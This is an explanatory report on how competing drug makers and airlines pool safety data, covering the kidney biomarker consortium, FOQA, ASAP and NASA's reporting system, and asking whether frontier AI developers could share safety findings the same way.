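# How rival firms share safety data in pharmaceuticals and aviation, and whether frontier AI developers can do the same

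## Why competitors pool safety data and what they keep private

Competing companies sometimes pool what they know about how their products fail or do harm. The best-known cases are drug makers, which pool results on the toxic effects of chemical compounds, and airlines, which pool recordings of ordinary flights and reports from their crews. Both keep most of their other knowledge from their competitors. A third party, often a non-profit or a body that includes the regulator, usually runs the exchange.

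In 1997, US airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards before they caused accidents. The group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, according to *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025). Drug makers began pooling data under financial strain. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, and that from 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) urged firms to share data and testing methods. Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, wants artificial intelligence (AI) companies to follow the airlines' example.

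### What "pre-competitive" means

Pre-competitive data are data that rivals can share because the data do not determine which firm wins customers. For example, every drug maker needs a urine test that shows early on whether a drug is damaging the kidneys. Doctors do not prescribe a drug because its maker had a better test, so a firm loses little if a competitor uses the same one. Firms keep the chemical structure of a drug candidate, a compound still in development, private because a rival that learned it early could start work on a close variant.

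The airline equivalent of the urine test is a pattern of unstable approaches, in which aircraft come in to land too fast, too steeply or out of line with the runway. If these cluster at one airport, every airline that lands there has reason to know about them. Each airline can still keep private what it earns on its routes there.

The boundary is often less clear than in these examples. The law professors Contreras and Vertinsky found no single accepted definition of "precompetitive" in the drug industry. Some definitions depend on the type of data, others on whether the results become public or on who takes part. A Pfizer executive they quote expected that some areas his firm then treated as competitive could later become shared. One proposal, Arch2POCM, would have opened up all research as far as phase 2 trials, which give the first real indication of whether a drug works in patients. Firms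 may also disagree because their businesses differ. A laboratory technique that is only a tool to a drug maker is the whole product to the company that sells it. Firms therefore have to negotiate the boundary, and calling research precompetitive gives them no legal protection, since US competition law does not recognise the category.

### Where the data come from

Before testing a new compound in people, a drug firm gives rising doses to animals, usually a rodent and one larger species. Pathologists examine the animals' organs under a microscope, and laboratories test blood and urine for safety biomarkers, which are measurable substances that signal organ damage. The firm uses the doses that did no harm to set a cautious first dose for people. Small phase 1 trials follow, often in healthy volunteers, then larger trials in patients. After approval, doctors and firms continue to report harmful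 reactions. Some standard biomarkers are not very specific. For decades doctors have checked for liver damage by measuring two enzymes in the blood, but muscle contains the same enzymes, so the result can mislead in a patient with a muscle disease. This example comes from *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, by the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that the FDA helped to set up.

Airlines routinely collect data from ordinary flights through Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), a voluntary programme. Besides the crash-resistant recorder used in accident investigations, many aircraft carry a second one that is easier to unload and can store over 2,000 kinds of measurement. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the airline gathers these recordings and uses software to search them for values beyond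 a threshold, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. A team of airline staff and pilots then removes false alarms, such as an aircraft that looked badly aligned only because it was switching to a parallel runway. Totals over many flights have proved more useful for finding root causes than details of any one flight. For example, if every aircraft type descends too fast at a certain airport, the problem is probably with the airport rather than with one type of aircraft or the way crews fly it.

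A recording shows that a crew came in too fast, but seldom why, so airlines rely on crews to explain. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an employee describes an event in writing, and a committee of FAA, company and union representatives reviews the report, as Econlib's *The Regulator as an Industry Ally* explains. In return, the programme largely protects the employee from punishment. Many of the reports concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

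### Why a firm would share

Serious harm is rare, and one firm may have too few flights or patients to notice a pattern in it. Suppose that a hazard arises once in 100,000 flights, and that each case is independent of the others. An operator with n flights a year should then expect λ = n/100,000 cases. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the chance of seeing at least three:

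P(N ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Three is a reasonable bar, because an airline can easily put a single case down to bad luck.

| | One airline | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in a year | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected cases (λ) | 0.5 | 100 |
| Chance of no case at all | 61% | practically nil |
| Chance of three or more | 1.4% | practically 100% |

The airline would average three cases in six years of flying. The pool is as large as 200 such airlines, and in a typical year about three of the 200 would see three or more cases by chance. Each of those might look for a fault in its own training, while about 120 others would see no cases and conclude that all was well. The pool would average a hundred cases a year, which analysts could compare to find what they have in common. Even if the airlines caught only one case in ten, the pool would still average ten a year, with a 99.7% chance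 of at least three.

The formula assumes that the hazard is equally likely everywhere and that all the airlines recognise it and record it in the same way, which takes some effort. Pooling also helps little if the pool is small. The Flight Safety Foundation once reported that the US programme that combines operators' data, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), held recordings of about 17,000 flights by business aircraft, against "many millions" by airlines. At the rate in the example, 17,000 flights would yield 0.17 cases. Some business operators have only one aircraft, and the business-aviation association NBAA tells its members that many of them cannot learn their own risks from their own data.

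The same arithmetic applies to drugs. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 people will include no cases of it. Contreras and Vertinsky report that 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007. Those reasons included serious reactions that the trials had not fully revealed. Such reactions occur sporadically around the world, and the doctors who see them often fail to diagnose them.

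A second motive is that customers may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. Isidore reported in *Fear of flying is pushing ticket sales down* that, after an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, Delta's chief executive told investors that bookings had stalled almost immediately. Sweeney (2025) reported in *Major US airlines warn demand is slowing* that bookings recovered a little, then fell again after a Delta flight overturned on landing in Toronto in February. This is weak evidence by itself, because the economy was faltering, government travel had dropped steeply, and an executive explaining a poor forecast has some reason to blame a crash.

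Studies of share prices give mixed evidence on whether a crash hurts other airlines. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found that a crash helps direct competitors because some passengers switch to them, but also hurts them because it frightens passengers away from the industry as a whole. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares fall after large disasters but rise when few people die. Airlines therefore share an interest in preventing catastrophes, but it is doubtful that they share one in preventing lesser accidents, from which a competitor may even profit. Airlines nonetheless avoid advertising themselves as safer than their competitors. In Marketplace's *When disasters happen all airlines are affected* (2015), the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said this is because most carriers fly the same aircraft, so an airline that cast doubt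 on a competitor's equipment would also cast doubt on its own.

Firms also pool safety data because regulators ask all of them for the same kind of proof. A drug maker gains little from inventing a better toxicity test if regulators do not know whether to trust the result. According to C-Path, companies developed newer tests, but their methods differed so much that regulators could not tell which to prefer. Joint evidence can show regulators which tests to trust. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, meaning it has formally accepted it for a stated use, any developer can rely on it for that use without submitting the evidence again. C-Path has an interest in this account, since it runs a consortium that won FDA qualification for kidney biomarkers, but sharing a qualified biomarker clearly saves each firm from repeating the work.

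Firms also pool data to avoid the cost of duplicating work. At a 2010 workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, a Pfizer researcher complained that every company had built more or less the same data systems and was "wasting large piles of money". Many of the speakers ran or had joined precompetitive collaborations, so their enthusiasm is no surprise. Duplication matters less for airlines, because each has its own reasons to record its flights. In *Aviation Safety* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, cited an FAA estimate that a FOQA programme covering 50 aircraft would save a net $892,000 a year, partly through lower fuel use and less engine maintenance. An airline that already collects the data for itself can add them to a pool at modest extra expense.

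### Why a firm would hold back

If everyone benefits from shared data, each firm would prefer that the others pay for it, which economists call free-riding. In the SNP Consortium of 1999, ten drug companies reportedly put in $3 million each to help map common variations in human DNA, and the consortium released the results publicly, with no early access for the companies that had paid. Contreras and Vertinsky explain that the companies paid anyway because they wanted the map made public before anyone could patent parts of it. Each member benefited from this even if its competitors did too. Airline pooling discourages free-riding more directly, because operators must take part to gain access to the combined findings.

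Liability is harder to overcome. A firm that records a hazard and shares the record creates evidence that it knew about the hazard. GAO reported in 1997 that worries about protecting the data were the main obstacle to FOQA at the large US airlines. Managers and pilots feared that the FAA or the company would use recordings to punish people, that journalists would obtain them under freedom-of-information law, and that lawyers would demand them in lawsuits. The Flight Safety Foundation has warned that courts and prosecutors were failing to keep volunteered safety information confidential, and has called for legislation to protect it.

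Firms fear journalists partly because they fear embarrassment, which can deter them from sharing data even when nobody has broken a rule. An airline that counts its unstable approaches honestly will look worse in a newspaper than one that does not count them. Doubts about the benefit can also be enough to keep firms away. The FAA invited airlines to disclose their own violations in exchange for relief from fines, but only 96 of the 3,031 eligible airlines had done so by September 1991, according to GAO's *FAA's Self-Audit and Reporting Programs* (1992). The airlines doubted that the programme would make flying more than marginally safer.

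Safety data can give away commercial secrets. PharmTech, a trade publication, notes that companies in drug-industry collaborations may at first hesitate to share insights that could help a competitor. A rival that sees a toxicity record with the compound's structure attached can learn what the firm is working on, and perhaps that the project is in trouble. A flight recording can show how much fuel an aircraft burned, from which a competitor could estimate costs. Firms usually deal with this by de-identifying the data, which means removing whatever would show which firm, person or product a record comes from. The FAA's guidance advises airlines to remove their names from summary data before the data leave the premises. Firms can then share warning signs while keeping the structures of unsold compounds, route profits and the identities of crews private.

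### What AI developers know that others do not

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model learns its abilities from enormous amounts of text and other data, and engineers don't write them in one by one, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. These tests, called capability evaluations, include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model can break into a practice computer network or whether its answers would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can run them long before release and on versions without safeguards. It also sees strange behaviour during training that never reaches the public, and after release it can study how users try to get round the safeguards. Outside testers depend on the access the developer grants them, and competitors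 mostly know what it publishes.

Higgins proposes a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to bring AI companies, regulators and academics together, and a button in every AI product that lets users report unsafe output to both the company and that body. Six large AI companies already exchange some information through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, so he is not quite right that AI companies appear to be working on safety individually. He also does not address a difficulty that airlines hardly have. An unstable approach is bad news for whoever flew it, whereas a test that finds a model very good at breaking into computers is both a warning and, to some customers, a selling point. Airlines and drug makers managed to separate the data they could share from the data that win customers under particular conditions: common hazards, regulators whom all of them had to satisfy, and protection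 for those who reported. Which of those conditions made the exchanges work, and which hold for AI?

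## Choosing a safety question that all the firms share: the kidney biomarker consortium

Having to satisfy the same regulator helps drug makers share data. C-Path runs the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), a group of drug companies that set out to learn which substances in urine show that a drug is damaging the kidneys. Every member needed the answer, none depended on selling it, and the FDA wanted it too. The consortium won formal acceptance of seven tests in rats about two years after its launch. It took another ten years to win acceptance of a test in people.

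### Why the standard kidney tests respond late

Each human kidney contains about a million filtering units. In each unit, a knot of tiny blood vessels, the glomerulus, lets fluid out of the blood, and a long tubule takes back most of the water and whatever else the body needs. As the water leaves, drugs in the remaining fluid become more concentrated, which is one reason they often damage the tubule.

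Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues (2010), in *Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury*, note that doctors have relied for over a century on two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea nitrogen. Muscles release creatinine at a fairly steady rate. When its level in the blood is stable, the kidneys remove as much as the muscles make:

creatinine made per hour = filtration rate × concentration in the blood

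The concentration of creatinine is therefore inversely proportional to the filtration rate. Losing half the filtration doubles creatinine, but losing a tenth raises it by only 11%. In the rat studies that the consortium later used, creatinine had to rise by 14 to 20% before it stood out from normal variation among healthy animals. The kidneys also have spare capacity, so filtration may barely fall until injury is extensive, and even then creatinine can take days to build up. Urea nitrogen has the further weakness of rising when a patient is dehydrated or digests more protein.

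A company that cannot detect early kidney damage in volunteers has to be wary of any compound that harms animals' kidneys. The National Academies' *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) lists kidney damage among the main reasons promising compounds fail. *Drug-induced kidney injury* (Connor, Roberts and Tong, 2024) attributes 8% of failures before human trials and 9% of failures during them to kidney injury. Some of the abandoned compounds may have been safe in people. The HIV drug efavirenz, for example, kills kidney cells in rats but not in monkeys or humans, because rats turn it into a toxic substance that the other species do not make. Scientists explained that difference, but companies usually drop a compound when no explanation can be found.

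### Why no company could solve the problem alone

Companies had newer tests of their own. Merck, for example, had screened gene activity in over forty studies, some of them on compounds it was developing, and found that a protein called trefoil factor 3 changed when the tubules were injured. When the FDA reviewed the protein, Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009) noted in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* that Merck was said to have studied it extensively but that they had received little background information about it. According to C-Path, no independent party had validated such tests, so regulators had little reason to trust a reassuring result.

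*The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) explains that regulators require much stronger evidence to qualify a biomarker than journals require to publish it, so publishing the test would not have been enough. Regulators qualify a biomarker only for a stated "context of use", which sets out how drug developers may use it and for what purpose, much like the label on a medicine.

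The commercial case for qualifying a safety test alone was also weak. When a regulator approves a drug, its maker collects the profits, but a qualified test helps every developer, including those that paid nothing towards it. Sharing the work at least divides the cost. By 2015 the consortium had 18 corporate members, which paid fees and contributed research, and the FDA added a grant. C-Path (2026) reports that 56% of the organisation's funding now comes from the FDA and its parent department. The regulator therefore rewarded the companies for sharing, by accepting the tests, and also helped pay for the work.

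### How the companies built a joint case

Federal health officials announced the consortium in 2006, and Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's deputy commissioner, called it a "shining example" of the work the agency wanted to see. The companies signed a legal agreement and formed a working group for each organ. The kidney group considered 22 markers and put forward seven, because it had too little data on most of the others. Researchers at Merck and Novartis had done most of the work, then passed their findings to the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. FDA laboratory scientists contributed their own rat experiments.

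The companies were supposed to check one another's tests, but for the kidney markers they did so only in part. All three laboratories measured kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), a protein that injured tubule cells make and shed into the urine. Novartis alone measured clusterin, cystatin C, beta-2-microglobulin and total protein, and Merck alone measured albumin and trefoil factor 3. Nobody split a urine sample between Merck and Novartis to see whether both got the same KIM-1 reading. Even so, the evidence for KIM-1 is good. Each laboratory calculated how high the protein had to rise to signal injury, and they got similar results of 1.87, 1.88 and 1.77 times the normal level, although they had used different strains of rat.

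Most of the compounds were old drugs or standard laboratory poisons. Novartis gave its rats the antibiotics gentamicin and vancomycin, the cancer drugs cisplatin and doxorubicin, the transplant drug tacrolimus, the diuretic furosemide, lithium and puromycin. It also tested two liver poisons to see whether the kidney markers would stay unchanged. Merck's eleven kidney poisons included gentamicin, cisplatin and another transplant drug, cyclosporine. The FDA used gentamicin, cisplatin, mercury and chromium. A company can share data on such compounds without revealing its plans to competitors. They are also better for testing the markers, because toxicologists already know where in the kidney the damage will appear. A second industry group, HESI, chose its compounds for that reason, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion ILSI/HESI Submission of Novel Renal Biomarkers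 for Toxicity*.

In at least one exception, Merck included a compound that the FDA's review identifies only as "carbapenem A", which reveals little beyond its class of antibiotic. The consortium's later work on the pancreas also lists "proprietary drug candidates" alongside the named poisons. A company can therefore contribute a result while withholding the compound's structure. Shared toxicology databases have since taken this approach much further.

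In a typical Novartis study, three groups of 24 male rats received a low, medium or high daily dose of a drug, and a fourth group received only the liquid that carried it. At four points in the study, the researchers collected urine overnight and then killed six rats from each group. A pathologist graded the damage in a slice of kidney from 0 (none) to 5 (severe), using terms the consortium had agreed on. The ten studies yielded 739 urine samples.

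### How accurate the new tests were

The companies scored each test by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen injured animal has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one:

AUC = P(reading if injured > reading if uninjured), counting ties as half

A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) gives these results for the Novartis rats:

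| Damage | Injured rats | New urine tests | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubules | 135 | KIM-1 0.89, clusterin 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Glomeruli | 41 | Cystatin C 0.90, beta-2-microglobulin 0.89, total protein 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Creatinine was barely better than chance at detecting damage to the glomeruli. In Merck's rats, KIM-1 and albumin outperformed both old tests. Trefoil factor 3 did not outperform the old tests, but it added some information when combined with those tests.

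The companies and the FDA disagreed about how to count rats that had received a kidney poison and had a high marker reading but whose kidneys looked normal under the microscope. The consortium wanted to exclude them, arguing that the marker might have risen before the damage became visible, or that one thin slice of one kidney might have missed it. The FDA's reviewers counted them as false alarms because nobody had shown that these animals would have developed damage. Vaidya and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for KIM-1 in their summary, with the disputed animals excluded. Including them lowers the Novartis figure only from 0.91 to 0.88, and KIM-1 beats the old tests either way. But including them also roughly doubles the level that signals injury, to 3.9 times normal, so a rat at three times normal would count as injured under the consortium's method but not under the FDA's.

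The new tests matter most when the damage is slight. Vaidya and colleagues set each test's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of healthy animals. KIM-1 then detected 71% of the Novartis rats with the mildest grade of tubule damage, compared with 48% for urea nitrogen and 29% for creatinine. These figures also exclude the disputed animals.

A more serious weakness was that the pathologists had known which rats received the poison when they graded the slides. The reviewers proposed that Merck and Novartis grade each other's slides. The consortium instead hired an outside pathologist, who regraded 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies without being told how most of the animals had been treated. Novartis reported that the two readings disagreed on whether an animal was injured in 42% of its cases. The outside pathologist saw some damage, nearly always of the mildest grade, in 53 of 57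 rats that Novartis had scored as undamaged. With the new grades, the AUC in these studies fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for KIM-1 and from 0.66 to 0.62 for creatinine. On Merck's slides, with the disputed animals counted, KIM-1 still performed better than the old tests, but albumin was not clearly better than them under either set of grades. The outside pathologist had used a different scale and ignored the agreed vocabulary, which may explain some of the gap. But KIM-1's score fell far more than creatinine's on Novartis's slides, so the company's original grading had probably exaggerated KIM-1's advantage.

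The FDA's own experiments also gave reason for caution, because KIM-1 rose less than creatinine in rats given the highest dose of mercury, even though their kidneys had the worst possible damage score. The reviewers suggested that dying cells may stop making the protein, or that mercury may alter it so that the test no longer detects it.

### What the regulators gave in return

The consortium sent its evidence to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in June 2007. By November it had added eight supplements, as the reviewers asked for readings for individual animals, checks on the laboratory methods, and separate results for mild damage. Woodcock accepted all seven biomarkers in a letter dated 14 April, the FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008). The two agencies announced the decision that June. In rat studies that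 support human trials, companies could now use KIM-1, albumin, clusterin and trefoil factor 3 as signs of tubule damage, and total protein, beta-2-microglobulin and cystatin C as signs of damage to the glomeruli or of tubules failing to reabsorb protein.

The permission covered only sudden injury in rats. Companies still had to run the old tests and examine the tissue, and neither agency accepted the markers for routine monitoring of people. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* reports that the new tests were optional, but that any company that ran them had to send the FDA the results. This created a risk for companies, because a more sensitive test may turn up damage that they then have to explain. What they mainly gained was certainty that the agencies would take results from these tests seriously.

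### From rats to people

While the FDA was still reviewing the rat data, Raymond Woosley, then head of C-Path, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the companies were planning a clinical trial to get the markers "used in medicine" (*Biomarker qualification*). The researchers eventually compared healthy volunteers with patients whose chemotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer, was known to harm the kidneys, according to Labmedica's *New Biomarkers to Improve Early Detection and Monitoring of Kidney Injury*. The consortium worked on this with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a non-profit that had its own biomarker programme. Two FDA doctors signed their assessment, *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* (Blank and Thompson, 2016), in December 2016, but the FDA did not make its decision until 2018.

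It was the FDA's first qualification of a safety biomarker for human trials, as BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) reported. The test combines six urine markers into one score. Three of them, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C, came from the rat list. The others were osteopontin, the protein NGAL and the enzyme NAG, which KIM-1 had clearly outperformed in the rats. Companies may use the score alongside the standard tests in phase 1 trials with healthy volunteers, when they already have reason to fear tubule damage. A trial doctor can use it to help judge whether a dose is harming the group of volunteers taking it, but the FDA did not qualify it for monitoring individual volunteers.

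The partners then proposed a panel of eight markers for people with normal kidney function. In September 2022 they submitted a plan for qualifying it, and the FDA accepted the plan in December 2024. C-Path's *FDA Accepts Qualification Plan for Urine Biomarker Panel* lists Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer among the project's funders, and says the partners intended to submit the full evidence in mid-2025.

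### Was the reward too small and too slow?

The obvious criticism is that another decade of work produced one score for groups of healthy volunteers, although patients are most at risk of kidney injury. In 2024, Connor and colleagues, two of whom work at the FDA, still described creatinine and urea nitrogen as the standard tests.

Sauer and colleagues, who worked for the consortium, reply that regulators' expectations for qualifying a marker are similar to those for approving a drug. They also point to letters of support, an interim reward that the FDA and EMA have issued since 2014 to encourage companies to try a promising marker and share what they find. The consortium received the first of these letters. Such a letter may attract data, but it does not commit the regulator to accepting the marker.

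The reply explains part of the delay. The FDA had said in 2008 that it would widen the permitted uses step by step, and many of its limits came from gaps in the companies' evidence. The companies had mostly reused studies designed to test compounds rather than markers, had examined one slice of one kidney per rat, and had gathered little data on whether the markers fell again as the kidney healed. But these gaps probably do not explain the whole delay, since the FDA took more than two years to accept a plan for the eight-marker panel, before it had the full evidence to review.

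Companies appear to be using the six kidney markers. According to a January 2026 announcement by C-Path, a paper by scientists from Genentech, Merck and C-Path describes cases in which the markers informed decisions about doses and whether to continue with a drug. The paper also reports that more registered trials have named the markers as safety measures since 2018. The scientists have a stake in the markers' success, and C-Path's announcement gives no number of trials, so the increase could be from a very low base. The consortium has meanwhile moved on to other organs. Its members have shared more than 90 animal studies and over ten clinical ones, and the FDA has qualified a liver marker that, unlike the standard enzymes, is nearly absent from muscle.

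### How to recognise a good shared question

A group choosing its first question should look for a gap in knowledge that hurts all its members and that none of them profits from. Every drug maker lost compounds to uncertainty about kidney damage, and none was likely to win patients by having a better urine test. It is a bad sign if one member sells the answer, as a maker of test kits might, or if only one member's products have the problem.

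It also helps if the members can begin with material that isn't secret. The kidney group used cisplatin and gentamicin, so it could start work before anyone had settled how to keep drug candidates confidential. If a question can't be studied without current candidates, the companies have to solve that problem first, and some may never solve it.

Firms need some way to find out that an answer is wrong. The kidney group used tissue slides as its standard, which was imperfect, but an outsider could check it, and the check revealed a real flaw. Damage to blood vessels also worries many companies, but it has been a harder problem. Sauer and colleagues report that the relevant proteins differ between animals and people. The consortium received letters of support for its blood-vessel markers, but not qualification.

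The shared question has to be one that somebody with authority wants answered. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010) describes the aim of sharing as agreement between the companies that will use a method and the regulator that will accept it. FDA and EMA reviewers told the consortium what was missing while it could still supply some of it. If no regulator or customer has said what it would do with the result, members have little reason to keep paying.

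Finally, the question should be narrow enough to finish answering, such as "Which urine proteins reveal sudden kidney injury in rats?" rather than "How can we make drugs safer?" The members should also decide how to count ambiguous cases before they see the data. The kidney group put this off, and so had to argue with its regulator about whether a poisoned rat with a normal-looking kidney counted as injured.

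## Protecting the people and airlines that report

No scientist in the kidney consortium risked a job by sharing results from rats. In aviation, however, much of the useful information starts with an employee admitting a mistake that nobody else may have noticed. A pilot who admits one could lose a licence or a job, and the airline could be fined or sued. The United States began to remove some of these risks after a crash in 1974.

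### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport. The aircraft was still 44 miles out when the controller cleared it for an approach without giving an altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a later part of the approach. He then noticed his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the part he was flying, but decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

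The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) blamed the crew's decision to descend, but traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures. The FAA had known for several years that the wording of those procedures confused people.

About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. That January their company had invited pilots to report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them, so the crew reported it. According to the NTSB, which did not name the airline, a company representative contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came to believe that controllers would now give this clearance closer to the airport and watch the flights on radar when they had time. The company also asked several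 of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. It therefore did not recommend that the FAA change anything, but it sent its own crews a notice that included the advice "Don't start down to final approach fix altitude without reviewing other altitude minimums."

United's warning was highly relevant to the TWA captain, but it went only to United's crews. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), which names United, explains that there was no accepted way to spread such a warning quickly through the industry. Accounts differ on what the FAA knew. NASA's history says United notified the agency. In an interview with AOPA, a private pilots' association, published as *Safety through confidentiality*, Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, said the FAA had replied that it did not know what to do with the information. The accounts are compatible if the warning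 never got beyond the tower. Witnesses also told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started a national reporting programme in spring 1975 but, according to Connell, received no reports in the first six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself because it also punished pilots. The union proposed NASA, which already researched human error in flying and had no power over anyone's licence.

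NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. Billings, a NASA scientist, reported that the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70.

The contrast between no reports and 1,464 is the best evidence that people care who receives their reports, but it has two weaknesses. Connell described the FAA's six months without a report more than forty years later, after spending part of her career at the system that replaced the FAA's. She also credited James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity for those who reported, and that immunity may explain some of the difference.

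### What NASA removes and when a pilot escapes a penalty

Each NASA form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analysts also remove any other identifying details, and airports often appear as "ZZZ" in the public database. NASA eventually destroys the original report. Keeping no record of the name protects the reporter better than a promise of secrecy, because NASA has nothing to hand over if someone demands it.

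The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two exceptions in which NASA passes on reports with the names still attached. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

The FAA may not use any other NASA report to punish someone, but it may learn of the same event elsewhere, for example from a controller. If it then finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

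- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned, date-stamped strip serves as proof. A pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in five years, because the FAA counts the recorded violation against the next request. A pilot who often breaks rules therefore gets little from the waiver.

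### How an ASAP committee decides a case

Because NASA keeps the pilots who report to it anonymous, nobody can identify and retrain those who need it. Under ASAP, which American Airlines began in 1994, employees report to their own company instead. The company knows who they are, so their protection depends on rules about what it and the FAA may do with the report.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee's airline, union and FAA members must all agree on each report, although each needs only to find the decision acceptable. If they cannot agree on a case in which someone may have broken a rule, the FAA member decides, and the union cannot block that decision. A 2018 law, which the FAA reprints in *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, requires committees to presume that a report qualifies, though they can still exclude it after review.

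| What the committee finds | What the FAA and the airline may do |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake | The committee can require training or counselling. The FAA takes no action against the employee. |
| A reckless or deliberate violation, or one outside the employee's job | The FAA learns the date, the flight and the apparent violation, but must gather its own evidence. |
| A possible crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification | The FAA and the airline may use the whole report against the employee. |

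The committee may also exclude someone who keeps making a mistake it has already tried to correct. It can accept a deliberate violation if the captain broke a rule to deal with an emergency. The airline may not base discipline on an ASAP report unless the case falls in the last row, but it may discipline an employee on evidence it obtained independently.

Sometimes an employee's report reveals that the airline broke a rule. The airline can avoid a penalty by disclosing the violation and fixing the cause, even if the FAA first learned of the problem from that report.

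### One altitude error, from report to remedy

Altitude errors are a natural example. They were the most common subject of ASAP reports from charter operators in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). The FAA (2000) also lists altitude-awareness schemes at USAir and Alaska Airlines among the trials that preceded the full programme. The following case is invented.

A controller tells a flight to descend to 11,000 feet. The first officer repeats the instruction correctly, but the captain, who is changing radio frequency, sets the autopilot to 10,000. The controller sees the aircraft pass 10,600 feet and tells the crew to climb. No other aircraft is near. That evening the captain sends an ASAP report to her airline. She also sends one to NASA, in case the committee rejects the first and she needs the waiver.

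The airline's ASAP manager passes the report to the committee. The first officer has not reported, so the committee invites him to. If he ignored the invitation, the committee would refer his part in the event to the FAA. He submits a report, and both pilots give the same account of the distraction. The committee finds nothing reckless or deliberate and accepts both reports. The FAA already has the controller's account. If it has opened its own case, it now hands that case to its committee member.

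The committee asks both pilots to take a training session on checking altitude settings. The airline records the session in the ASAP database but keeps it out of their personnel files. If the captain failed to complete the training, the committee would exclude her report and refer the event to the FAA.

The committee then finds that five other crews have made the same mistake while changing frequency. It recommends that both pilots confirm the altitude setting aloud before either touches the radio. The airline may decline, but the ASAP manager has to record why. At its annual review, the committee checks whether the error has become rarer. Fining the captain would have given the other five crews good reason to keep quiet, and the FAA would have had little chance of finding the pattern.

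### Recordings, journalists and courts

Pilots choose whether to write a report, but FOQA equipment records every flight, including mistakes that the crew never noticed. Under a federal rule, 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA may not use data from an approved FOQA programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA summary data. The FAA, the airlines and the pilots' unions spent about ten years developing legal protections before the agency issued its FOQA guidance in 2004, according to Rosenkrans's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*.

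An agency that promises not to punish people for reporting may still have to release its files to journalists. A statute (49 U.S.C. 40123) and its implementing rule (14 CFR Part 193) allow the FAA to withhold volunteered safety information, and the FAA has applied them to ASAP reports. In 2012 Congress added 49 U.S.C. 44735, which bars the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted ASAP and FOQA data under freedom-of-information law.

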